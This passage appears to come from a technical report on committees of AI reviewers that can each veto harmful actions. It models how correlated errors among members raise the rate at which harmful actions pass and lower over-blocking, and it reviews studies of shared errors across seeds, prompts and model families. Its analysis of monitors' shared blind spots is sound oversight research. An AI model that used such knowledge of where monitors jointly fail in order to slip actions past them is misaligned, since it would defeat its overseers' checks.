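U is common to all members and measures how easy the action is, while ξ differs for each member. Both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number r is the correlation between two members' hidden scores. The threshold is set to match the member's error rate, so it is −0.84 for 20% and −1.64 for 5%.

Once U is known, the members err independently, and each does so with probability

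θ(U) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × U) / √(1 − r)],

where p is a or m, Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal value falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. Averaging θ(U)^n over all values of U gives M_n, and averaging (1 − θ(U))^n gives 1 − B_n.

For errors to have a correlation of 0.2, the correlation between hidden scores, r, has to be about 0.36 for harmful actions and 0.49 for acceptable ones. On a harmful action of middling difficulty (U = 0), each member has about a 15% chance of a miss, and ten members almost never all miss it. At U = −2, each member has a 67% chance of a miss, and all ten miss it about 2% of the time. Only about one harmful action in 44 is that hard or harder, but these actions account for most of M_10. Numerical integration gives an M_5 of 1.2%, an M_10 of 0.24%, a B_5 of 16.7% and a B_10 of 24.9%.

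Turkmen and colleagues fitted the model to twelve language models' answers to medical questions and found an average correlation of 0.55 between hidden scores. The fitted model also closely reproduced how often different numbers of the language models were wrong at once.

**The shared-cause model.** This model assumes that all members decide as one on a fraction w of actions and independently on the rest. When they decide as one, the whole committee has the error rate of a single member. The rates are

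B_n = w × a + (1 − w) × [1 − (1 − a)^n],

M_n = w × m + (1 − w) × m^n.

The error correlation between any two members equals w, so w is 0.2 here. The ten members decide together on 20% of occasions, and on those occasions they miss 20% of harmful actions, which contributes 4 percentage points to M_10. The occasions when they decide independently add almost nothing. B_10 is 33.1%, with 1 percentage point from joint decisions and 32.1 from independent ones.

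Engineers use a similar method, the beta-factor model, for redundant safety equipment. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes, such as floods or maintenance mistakes, that disable all the components at once. Despite its name, the model is unrelated to the beta distribution.

| Model | B_2 | B_5 | B_10 | M_2 | M_5 | M_10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 9.75% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 4.0% | 0.032% | 0.00001% |
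| Beta-binomial | 8.8% | 16.5% | 23.9% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 0.19% |
| One-factor Gaussian | 8.8% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 7.2% | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Shared cause | 8.8% | 19.1% | 33.1% | 7.2% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

In every model, correlation changes the pass-through rate by a much larger factor than it changes the over-blocking rate. With ten members, correlation in the beta-binomial model reduces over-blocking by about 40% but multiplies the pass-through rate by more than 18,000. In the shared-cause model, it reduces over-blocking by less than a fifth and multiplies the pass-through rate by about 390,000.

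The changes can rank the other way when measured in percentage points. In the beta-binomial model, correlation leads a ten-member committee to permit 162 more of every 1,000 acceptable actions and 2 more of every 1,000 harmful ones. A two-member committee permits about 10 more acceptable actions per 1,000 and 32 more harmful ones. Whether a committee gains from shared errors therefore depends on its size, how many actions of each kind it sees, and how much worse it is to permit a harmful action than to block a good one. The enormous multipliers don't show whether it gains, because they result from an independent M_10 that was close to zero.

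The two models give the same results for two members because they have the same a, m and ρ. With ten members, however, M_10 is about 21 times as high in the shared-cause model as in the beta-binomial model. The shared-cause model also blocks more acceptable actions, 33.1% instead of 23.9%. On most actions its members still act independently and find separate things to veto, and when they act together the extra members provide no protection. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe shared failures, since the chance of failing together probably varies from one input to another. A developer who knows only that the correlation is 0.2 cannot tell whether ten members will miss one harmful action in 500 or one in 25.

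### How quickly the pass-through rate falls

The differences between the models become much larger as more members join. The table uses the same rates and correlation as before.

| Model | Harmful actions passed per million, 10 members | 20 members | 100 members | B_100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.1 | about 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁶⁴ | 99.4% |
| Beta-binomial | 1,880 | 265 | 2 | 49% |
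| One-factor Gaussian | 2,440 | 460 | 9 | 57% |
| Shared cause | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 81% |

With independent errors the decline is exponential, since every new member divides M_n by five.

In the beta-binomial model, M_n eventually declines as a power law, roughly in proportion to n^(−3.2), where 3.2 is (1 − m)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Doubling a large committee therefore divides M_n by about nine, but adding a fixed number of members helps less as the committee grows. M_n behaves similarly in the Gaussian model but declines more slowly. In the shared-cause model, M_n quickly reaches a floor of w × m, or 4%, after which adding members only increases the number of acceptable actions that are blocked.

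For members drawn separately from one population, the hardest harmful actions determine which of these patterns occurs. If even the hardest action has a miss rate safely below 100%, M_n eventually declines exponentially, though it may do so more slowly than the average miss rate suggests. In the example with obvious and subtle actions, each extra member catches 65% of the subtle ones, so M_n eventually falls by a factor of almost three with each member. If there are actions with miss rates arbitrarily close to 100%, but none that everyone misses, M_n keeps falling but more slowly than any exponential. If there are harmful actions that every possible member misses, M_n can never fall below the share of such actions.

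Turkmen and colleagues prove that the Gaussian model has a different kind of floor. Even the best possible way of combining an unlimited number of answers gets a certain fraction of questions wrong. This is consistent with the table, where the Gaussian M_n keeps falling toward zero, because a veto committee can reduce its misses without limit by accepting any number of false vetoes. In the Gaussian model, B_n rises toward 100% as M_n falls.

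A floor can exist even if the correlation is almost zero. Suppose every member misses the same 0.1% of harmful actions, and each independently misses 20% of the rest. The error correlation between two members is only 0.004, which would be very hard to distinguish from zero in a test of ordinary size. M_n also starts close to the values the independent formula predicts, at 20.1% for one member, 4.1% for two and 0.9% for three. But it then levels off at 0.1%, so ten members let through more than 9,000 times as many harmful actions as the formula predicts.

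## Measuring how far the members' errors overlap

Error rates and a single correlation don't determine B_n and M_n, so a developer has to test the committee itself. The test needs a set of acceptable actions and a set of harmful ones, both similar to what the committee will review and labeled by someone other than its members. Every member votes on every action without seeing the other votes, and the developer records each vote and tabulates the errors separately for each set.

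A working committee can stop as soon as one member objects, but during the test every member has to vote on every action. Otherwise the record would contain later members' votes only on actions that earlier members let pass. The developer also needs a rule for unusable answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked ten language-model judges to pick the better of two responses, and left out 62 of 1,195 comparisons because at least one judge gave no usable answer. In a test of a veto committee, the developer should count an unusable answer the way the system will treat it in practice, which may be as a veto.

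For each pair of members, the developer can then compute the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to errors that either happen or don't. If two members have error rates e_1 and e_2, and both err on a fraction p_12 of the actions, then

φ = (p_12 − e_1·e_2) / √[e_1(1 − e_1)·e_2(1 − e_2)].

φ is the error correlation ρ from the earlier examples. When two members each missed 200 of 1,000 harmful actions and shared 120 of those misses, φ was (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.5.

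The correlation φ between two members' errors can reach 1 only if the members have the same error rate. Two of Knight and Leveson's programs, with 231 and 37 failures, have a φ of only 0.40, although the weaker program failed in every case where the stronger one did. The developer should therefore keep the raw counts of shared errors next to the correlations.

### Counting how often nobody objects

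The developer can also estimate B_n and M_n by counting cases in the same record, without calculating a correlation or fitting a model. If a committee blocks 200 of 1,000 acceptable actions, the 95% confidence interval for B_n runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

M_n is harder to estimate because the count of joint misses is often zero. If the true pass-through rate is M_n, the committee catches all of N harmful actions with probability (1 − M_n)^N, which falls to 5% when M_n is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 harmful actions with no joint misses, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that M_n is below 1%.

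If a committee blocks every action in a test of 100 harmful actions, that is only weak evidence that its members' errors are independent. Five independent members who each miss 20% of harmful actions will all miss the same one 0.032% of the time (M_5), and their committee would block all 100 in 97% of such tests. With the same miss rate and a correlation of 0.2, M_5 might be 1.1%, and the committee would still block all 100 in a third of such tests. The second committee lets through about 34 times as many harmful actions as the first, but a developer could easily see both block all 100.

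The rule of three also assumes that the actions are independent draws from those the committee will face. Three hundred rewordings of ten scams are closer to a sample of 10 than to a sample of 300.

### Wrong labels and mixed tables

A wrong label can look like a shared error. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions labelled harmful are really acceptable, and five independent members each veto 5% of acceptable actions and miss 20% of harmful ones. On average, all five will correctly stay silent on about 8 of the 10 mislabelled actions and will all miss about 0.3 of the 990 truly harmful ones. The developer will then measure an M_5 of about 0.8% instead of 0.032%, which is about 25 times too high.

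This problem barely changes the pairwise correlation. In the example, φ rises from zero to only 0.03. Similarly, when Hossain and colleagues deliberately flipped between 1% and 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation moved only from 0.208 to 0.226. Their result supports using average correlations from imperfectly labelled data, but it does not show that counts of unanimous silence from such data are reliable.

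Mislabelling harmful actions as acceptable matters much less. If 10 of 1,000 actions labelled acceptable are really harmful, the members will veto nearly all of them, and the measured B_5 rises from 22.6% to 23.4%. So a developer with limited time to check labels should start with the actions labelled harmful that nobody vetoed. It helps to mix in some other actions and hide the votes from the checker, who may otherwise side too readily with a unanimous committee.

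Mixing the two collections in one table also distorts the correlation, even if the developer has already converted votes into errors. Suppose two members each veto 1% of acceptable actions and miss 40% of harmful ones. Within each collection, their errors are independent, so φ is zero. If the collections are the same size, the pooled φ is 0.23, because both members err mostly on harmful actions. If one member instead vetoes 40% of acceptable actions and misses 1% of harmful ones, the pooled φ is −0.23.

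### Limits on B_n from pairs alone

A developer who has only pairwise results, perhaps from published correlations or from tests that compared two members at a time, can still set limits on B_n. Let S1 be the sum of the members' false-veto rates, and let S2 be the sum, over all pairs, of how often both members veto the same acceptable action. For five members with a at 5% and ρ at 0.2, S1 is 25%. Each of the ten pairs shares vetoes on 1.2% of acceptable actions, so S2 is 12%.

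An action that j members veto appears j times in S1 and j(j − 1)/2 times in S2. S1 − S2 therefore counts an action once if one or two members veto it, and less than once if more do. It can't exceed B_5, so B_5 is at least 13.0%. B_5 equals 13.0% only if no action receives more than two vetoes.

For the upper limit, the developer subtracts a smaller amount:

B_n ≤ S1 − 2·S2/n.

This expression counts an action once if one member or all five veto it, and more than once if two, three or four members do. Here it equals 25% − 4.8%, or 20.2%. B_5 must therefore lie between 13.0% and 20.2%, so it cannot be the 22.6% expected if the members' errors were independent.

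In larger committees, S1 − S2 can fall below zero and become useless. The general lower limit, which statisticians call the Dawson-Sankoff bound, is

B_n ≥ 2·S1/(k + 1) − 2·S2/[k(k + 1)],

where k is one more than the whole-number part of 2·S2/S1. With ten members and the same rates, k is 3 and B_10 lies between 16.0% and 39.2%. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) describes this as the best possible lower limit for anyone who knows only S1 and S2. The upper limit is the best possible in the same sense, according to Patil and Tanaka (2021), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*.

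If some pairs overlap much more than others, Hunter's bound gives a tighter upper limit. The developer links pairs of members until all are connected, without making a loop, choosing the links with the largest total overlap, and subtracts that total from S1. Suppose three members each veto 5% of acceptable actions. Two share vetoes on 4% of acceptable actions, and the third shares only 0.25% with each of them. The formula with S2 gives an upper limit of 12% for B_3, while Hunter's bound gives 10.75%, just above the lower limit of 10.5%.

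Patil and Tanaka tested these bounds on the chance that a robot hits an obstacle somewhere along its path. Over 100 simulated paths, the upper limit from S1 and S2 was off by 38% on average, and Hunter's by 9%. A robot's risk at one moment is closely tied to its risk at the next, so the links capture most of the overlap. Hunter's limit would probably have the same advantage for a committee that includes near-copies of one model.

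Pairwise results can correct an estimate of over-blocking, but they barely constrain the pass-through rate. With m at 20% and ρ at 0.2, two members both miss 7.2% of harmful actions, and M_5 could be anywhere from zero to 7.2%. That range includes the independent prediction of 0.032%, even though the correlation shows that the members are not independent.

### Nine models on the same 1,000 questions

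In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) carried out much of this procedure with nine language models from seven developers. The main dataset contained 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The models' error rates ranged from 28.2% to 35.6%.

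The average φ over the 36 pairs of models was 0.391, with individual pairs between 0.161 and 0.603. Kohli converted this average into an effective number of members with a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If n members have the same error rate and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if their errors were independent. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent members whose average would vary just as much. For nine members and a correlation of 0.391, that number is 2.18.

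Kohli repeated the measurement under several conditions and found that the result did not depend on any one way of asking the questions. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the possible answers, or adding randomness to the models' output left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. It fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step before answering, because their errors became more correlated. Two other datasets of 1,000 items each gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a task that asked models to pick the better of two responses gave 1.99.

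Item difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation if disagreement among the human annotators is a good measure of difficulty. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar annotator disagreement, and the average φ fell to 0.060. However, the items that are difficult for models may differ from those that are difficult for people, so difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's sense could still explain the rest of the correlation.

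Models from the same family shared only slightly more errors than models from different families. The two OpenAI models had a φ of 0.437 and the two Meta models 0.435, while the average across families was 0.389. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest φ, at 0.603. Choosing the best model from each of the seven families lowered the effective number to 1.93.

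Two same-family pairs are weak evidence, and other studies disagree. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels, found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found more shared errors within families on one dataset and fewer on another. A developer can't safely infer the overlap from which companies built the models.

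### An effective number applies to one quantity

In Kohli's item counts, all nine models on the panel were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors were independent, the probability that all nine are right would be the product of their accuracy rates, and the probability that all are wrong would be the product of their error rates. The last column shows how many independent models with typical error rates would produce each observed frequency.

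| Event | Observed | Independent prediction | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine right | 29% | 2.9% | 3.1 |
| All nine wrong | 5.1% | 0.004% | 2.6 |

Both effective numbers differ from 2.18. A developer who used 2.18 for both events would predict that all nine are right on 42% of items and all wrong on 8.6%. If every error were a false veto, the predicted over-blocking rate would be 58%, compared with an actual rate of 71%. If every error were a miss, the predicted pass-through rate would be 8.6%, compared with an actual rate of 5.1%.

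These errors are misclassifications, such as mistaking a contradiction for a neutral pair of sentences, and they didn't block any action. Models that are wrong on a third of items would also make very poor committee members. Some of the shared errors may reflect doubtful labels. On 22 of the 51 items that every model got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the official answer. But the other 29 items are still more than 700 times the number expected if the models' errors were independent.

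The overlap also varied with the correct answer. The effective number was 1.90 for items where the second sentence followed from the first, 1.85 for contradictions and 2.40 for neutral pairs. A single figure for the whole dataset hides these differences, just as a table that pooled false vetoes and misses would hide a difference between them.

Kohli was mainly interested in majority voting. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. A typical member was right on 67.5%, and a majority of three independent members with that accuracy would be right on 75.2%. The panel's majority vote was therefore equivalent to between one and three independent members. This is consistent with the panel's effective number of 2.18, but the two may not agree for other panels. Hossain and colleagues, whose ten judges had an effective number of 3.5, caution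 that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

For a veto committee, the mismatch can be much larger. With ten members and a correlation of 0.2, the Kish formula gives an effective number of 3.6 under either model. Matching B_10 takes 5.3 independent members in the beta-binomial model and 7.8 in the shared-cause model, while matching M_10 takes 3.9 and 2.0. An effective number fitted to majority voting therefore does not give the odds of a veto.

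The Kish formula also has a ceiling of 1/ρ, about 2.6 for Kohli's panel, which limits how much an average can improve. Over-blocking by a veto committee has no such limit, because each additional member can still veto something that nobody else has.

### Fitting a model and testing it on new actions

A developer needs a model of the whole group to estimate rates too small to measure by counting, or to predict what will happen with members that haven't yet been tested together. One option is Turkmen and colleagues' Gaussian model, which statisticians call a Gaussian copula when each pair has its own correlation. They fitted it to one pair of language models at a time, by finding the correlation between hidden scores that reproduced how often both models were wrong.

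An Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets, is another. It gives each pattern of errors a probability proportional to

exp(Σ h_i·x_i + Σ W_ij·x_i·x_j),

where x_i is 1 if member i errs and 0 otherwise. The number h_i controls how often member i errs, and W_ij, which the formula adds up over all pairs, controls how strongly members i and j err together. Among all the models that match the members' error rates and pairwise correlations, this one assumes the least additional structure.

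The two models can give the same joint probabilities for every pair of members but different probabilities that no member vetoes. The table compares them for ten members with a = 5%, m = 20%, and ρ = 0.2 for both kinds of action.

| Model | B_10 | M_10 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 24.9% | 0.24% |
| Ising | about 30% | about 0.5% |

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) used Ising models to combine the votes of six language models. Letting the couplings W_ij depend on which of the two answers was true raised accuracy from 88% to 90% on relevance, from 77% to 79% on toxicity and from 64% to 68% on the accuracy of summaries. This supports fitting the couplings separately for acceptable and harmful actions. But the paper evaluated the Ising models by how often the combined answer was right, which doesn't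 test how well they predict how often all six language models stay silent.

Neuroscientists have studied unanimous silence more closely, because they want to know how often all the neurons in a group are inactive at once. Shimazaki, Sadeghi and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous silence organizes structured higher-order interactions in neural populations*, fitted Ising models to 1,000 groups of ten neurons. The frequency of joint silence differed significantly from the model's prediction in 156 groups, and it was higher than predicted in 154 of them. A thresholded Gaussian model, similar to the one above, reproduced the pattern.

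*Spin glass models for a network of real neurons* (2009) reports an Ising model of 40 neurons that underestimated joint silence by a few percent and slightly overestimated how often many neurons fired together. If AI members behaved like these neurons, an Ising model would overstate both B_n and M_n. In the table, it also gives higher values for both than the Gaussian model does. But neurons are poor evidence about language models, and the Ising model was not detectably wrong in most of Shimazaki and colleagues' groups.

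The developer should test any fitted model on actions that were not used to fit it. Turkmen and colleagues compared their model's predictions with the same answers they had used to fit it, and they pooled true statements with false ones. Their close match therefore does not show that the model would predict joint misses on new harmful actions. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest comparing models by how well they predict votes on held-out items. For a veto committee, the comparison should focus on cases where no member vetoes, since a model can predict most voting patterns well and still be wrong about a rare one. All rewordings of an action should go into the same set, either fitting or test, so that the test actions are new.

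In the ten-member example, the Gaussian model predicts that the committee will block 249 of 1,000 new acceptable actions, and the Ising model predicts about 300. The standard deviation of such a count is around 14, so the test will usually show which model is closer. For 2,000 new harmful actions, the models predict about 5 and 10 joint misses, and a count of 7 would be compatible with both. A model that accurately predicts blocks of acceptable actions may still be wrong about joint misses, because the members may share misses in a different way from false vetoes.

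The developer will see more joint misses in smaller groups within the committee. Any three of the ten members would jointly miss roughly 70 of the 2,000 harmful actions, enough to reveal a badly fitting model. But a shared blind spot as small as the earlier one of 0.1% could still go unnoticed in these counts. The developer needs about 3,000 harmful actions to have a 95% chance of including at least one that falls in that blind spot.

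## What to expect from models trained in similar ways

A developer can measure how much the members' errors overlap only once the members exist. Until then, the best guide is research on models that differ in known ways. Two models may differ in the random seed that started their training, the examples used for fine-tuning (a shorter round of training for a particular task), the much longer pretraining run before it, the architecture (the layout of the network), or the company that built them. They may also differ only in their prompts. Studies measure overlap in different ways and rarely count vetoes, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

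### Copies that differ only in their random seed

A neural network's output depends on its weights, which are numbers that start out random. Training adjusts them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Many different sets of weights fit the examples about equally well, and a new random seed leads to a different set because the seed determines the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. Networks trained with different seeds tend to agree on inputs where the examples determine the answer and may disagree on other inputs.

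A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same task from different random starts. Other methods draw several networks from a limited region of possible weights. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) describes a 2019 finding by Fort and colleagues that networks drawn this way made similar predictions even though their weights differed. The members of a committee built from such networks would mostly object to the same actions.

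Pretraining a language model is expensive, so developers usually change the random seed only for fine-tuning and start all the copies from the same pretrained weights. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They reported how often two copies gave the same answer and how often both gave the right answer.

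For tasks with only two possible answers, these figures also give the error correlation and bounds on how often at least one of the five copies dissents. If the copies split four to one, 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, and if they split three to two, 6 do. The share of questions with any dissent must therefore lie between the pairwise disagreement rate divided by 0.6 and the same rate divided by 0.4.

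| Task | Average accuracy | Spread between seeds (standard deviation) | Two copies disagree | At least one of five dissents | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions about a passage | 85.1% | 0.2 points | 5.2% | 9–13% | about 0.8 |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 94.5% | 0.2 points | 3.2% | 5–8% | about 0.7 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | 68.4% | 2.8 points | 20.9% | 35–52% | about 0.5 |
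| COPA: which of two causes or effects is likelier? | 73.2% | 12.8 points | 32.4% | 54–81% | about 0.2 |

Accuracy on COPA varied by many points from seed to seed, so its low correlation comes partly from copies that had learned the task badly. WiC is better evidence of how much disagreement different seeds can produce, because its copies were about equally accurate and still disagreed on a fifth of the questions.

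Published averages on BoolQ imply that at least one of five copies is wrong on 18% to 25% of the questions, compared with 56% for five independent models. All five copies are wrong on 4.5% to 12.3% of the questions, compared with 0.0075% for independent models. This overlap would cut the rate of wrongly blocked actions by more than half if the errors were false vetoes, but if they were misses, it would let through at least 600 times as many actions that should be blocked.

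### Ambiguity as a measure of dissent

Research on predictive multiplicity asks a closely related question. A prediction problem has this property if models of nearly equal accuracy give conflicting answers to the same case. Marx, Pin Calmon and Ustun, in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), start with a baseline model h₀ and consider every competing model h whose error is at most a small amount ε higher. They then define two quantities over N cases:

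ambiguity = the share of cases x on which at least one competing model has h(x) ≠ h₀(x),

discrepancy = the largest share of cases on which any single competing model has h(x) ≠ h₀(x).

Discrepancy and ambiguity can be far apart. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports a result for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. When competing models could be up to 1% less accurate than the baseline, the competitor that differed most from the baseline did so on just over 17% of cases (the discrepancy), while at least one competitor differed from it on 44% of cases (the ambiguity).

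*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that ambiguity equals the abstention rate of a system that declines to answer whenever a competing model conflicts with the baseline. A veto committee also blocks actions that every member vetoes, so on acceptable actions, B_n is the share on which members conflict plus the share that all of them veto. Members conflict on a harmful action when at least one catches it and at least one misses it. Harmful actions that every member misses produce no conflict, so a high ambiguity doesn't imply a low M_n.

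Ambiguity is also a worst case over every competing model, so it doesn't measure how much a handful of copies would disagree. Marx and his coauthors could search the whole set of competing models for simple linear models. That search isn't feasible for neural networks, so *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) estimates ambiguity from 100 sampled models. Any conflict found in the sample is real, but the sample can miss others, so the estimate is a lower limit.

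*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) comes closest to studying a veto committee of retrained copies. It compared language models that were fine-tuned to flag toxic statements and differed only in their random seed. The copies gave conflicting verdicts on 34% of the statements in a large dataset. If a website removed every statement that any copy flagged, it would remove all of these as well as the statements that every copy flagged. Some of the extra removals would be correct, but the conflict rate doesn't show how many.

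The copies also disagreed on 38% of statements about race but only 20% of misogynistic or misandrist ones. Adding copies would therefore change the treatment of some topics much more than others, and a single B_n for all acceptable statements would hide this difference.

### Models that differ only on unfamiliar inputs

Extra copies of a model may not be redundant even if they all score alike on a test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. These models may rely on different features of the input, so their answers can diverge when those features stop occurring together.

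D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different random seeds. On the usual ImageNet test, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

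They also used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings. Two copies disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of these objects and on 50.9% of the ObjectNet pictures. If disagreement about actions resembles disagreement about images, copies that rarely differ in testing could veto much more often when the committee faces an unfamiliar situation.

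The copies disagreed more on the unfamiliar pictures in ObjectNet, but they still shared many errors. Their accuracy there averaged only 25.9%. Any two copies agreed on 49.1% of the pictures, and they can't both have been right on more than about 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%. Both were wrong, with the same answer or different ones, on at least 48%.

A larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger collection of images before fine-tuning, was more stable. Two copies disagreed on 9.4% of the ordinary pictures and 25.3% of the ObjectNet ones. Its accuracy on pixelated images was 55.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. In this comparison, scale and broader training reduced the instability but did not remove it.

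Medical images gave similar results. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two copies' predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable for the familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly for the new one.

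Evidence from a much larger language model fits this account. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change in data or training recipe tested. All three copies, trained with different seeds, reasoned in Greek every time, but they failed to give a final answer in the requested form at rates ranging from 3% to 41%. If a veto committee treated an unusable answer as an objection, the seed alone could determine whether a member blocked about 3% of actions or about 41%.

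Underspecification explains why copies differ, but some failures come from the training data and affect every copy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. The marks helped predict the right label in the training data, so every copy could improve its accuracy by using them. Similarly, if reviewers are trained on past decisions in which nobody objected to a certain kind of fraud, retraining them with new seeds will tend to reproduce the omission, because new seeds mainly change behavior that the training data don't determine.

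### Changing the data, the architecture or the training method

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 image classifiers to see which changes in training make errors less alike. They kept mostly to models with between 74% and 78% accuracy and measured how often exactly one of two models was right. If both models have error rate e and error correlation φ, that share is

2e(1 − e)(1 − φ),

so a higher share means a lower correlation. It rose steadily as they moved from a new seed to new training settings, then to a new architecture, a new training objective and finally a new dataset.

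The largest differences came from models that learned from images and captions on the web instead of the labelled photographs in ImageNet. One of these was better than an ordinary ResNet-50 at recognizing manufactured objects but worse at natural ones, much like the earlier example of two training methods with opposite weaknesses. When Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the predictions of a ResNet-50 with 76.5% accuracy and a web-trained model with 75.5%, accuracy rose to 83.4%. The models trained on different datasets often had different objectives and architectures too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

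*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) separated the effects of training data and architecture more directly. Two ResNet-50 models, one trained on ordinary photographs and the other on artificially restyled ones, made less similar errors than two different architectures trained on the same photographs. The paper suggests that any sufficiently flexible network learns the same shortcuts from the same data. This gives developers who want less similar errors some reason to vary the training data before the architecture.

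*Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) found that language models pretrained on different text made less similar errors than models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. But combining the predictions of differently pretrained models did not improve accuracy significantly more than combining those of similar ones. A veto committee might still benefit from different pretraining, because one member can block an action alone, whereas a wrong but more confident model can outweigh a correct one when predictions are combined.

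### New samples, prompts and roles

The easiest way to enlarge a committee is to ask one model several times. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested how much this helps with Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that people can't simply look up. They collected about 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each error as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus that of the true value, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

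Across the questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. For any one question, repeated answers varied independently around the model's average. But that average was usually wrong, and asking again doesn't correct it, so combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%.

The correlations are between numerical errors rather than vetoes, so they give only a rough idea of how a committee could perform. Suppose two members each miss 20% of harmful actions and follow the one-factor Gaussian model. If their hidden scores have a correlation of 0.906, as for two samples from one model, about 15% of harmful actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.591, as for two different models, about 10% do, and with independent scores 4% do. In this example, adding a second sample from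 the same model raises the share of harmful actions stopped by about 5 percentage points, and adding a different model raises it by about 10.

Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. The spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team's combined answer changed by about 1% at most. Letting members see one another's answers reduced the spread within teams by 93% but left the shared part of the error essentially unchanged.

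Giving members different instructions helped slightly more. In one test, each member of a mixed team received a different estimation method, such as comparing the quantity with a known one or bracketing it between two limits, and the team's error fell by 4.6%. This was one of six changes to the prompts, and the result was no longer statistically significant once Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected for the number of tests.

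*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested a different kind of variation. Models translated descriptions of what a program should do into precise logical statements, either twice in one formal language or once in each of two. When both translations were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time with one language and 21.9% with two. On a second set of problems, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Using two languages therefore makes mistakes easier to notice by comparing the translations, but a veto committee doesn't compare its members' reasons, so two members who misread a harmful action in different ways may both fail to veto it.

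None of these experiments gave members different things to look for, unlike the earlier example with privacy, copyright and security reviewers. Such roles change what each member objects to, not just how it reaches an answer, so they may produce more separate vetoes than a change of wording. They may also reduce shared misses if the underlying model can recognize the harm when told to look for it.

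### Models from different companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, has the broadest evidence on separately developed models. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
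|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Almost every pair of models agreed more often than they would by chance. The most striking pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Converting agreement on wrong answers into shared vetoes requires the paper's other figures. Its regressions estimate how often a typical pair of models agrees overall, when at least one is wrong, and when both are wrong. Together, these rates determine how often both models err, and therefore the error correlation φ. The values below are approximate because they combine three separately fitted regressions.

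| Pair of models | φ on Hugging Face | φ on HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 0.45 | 0.40 |
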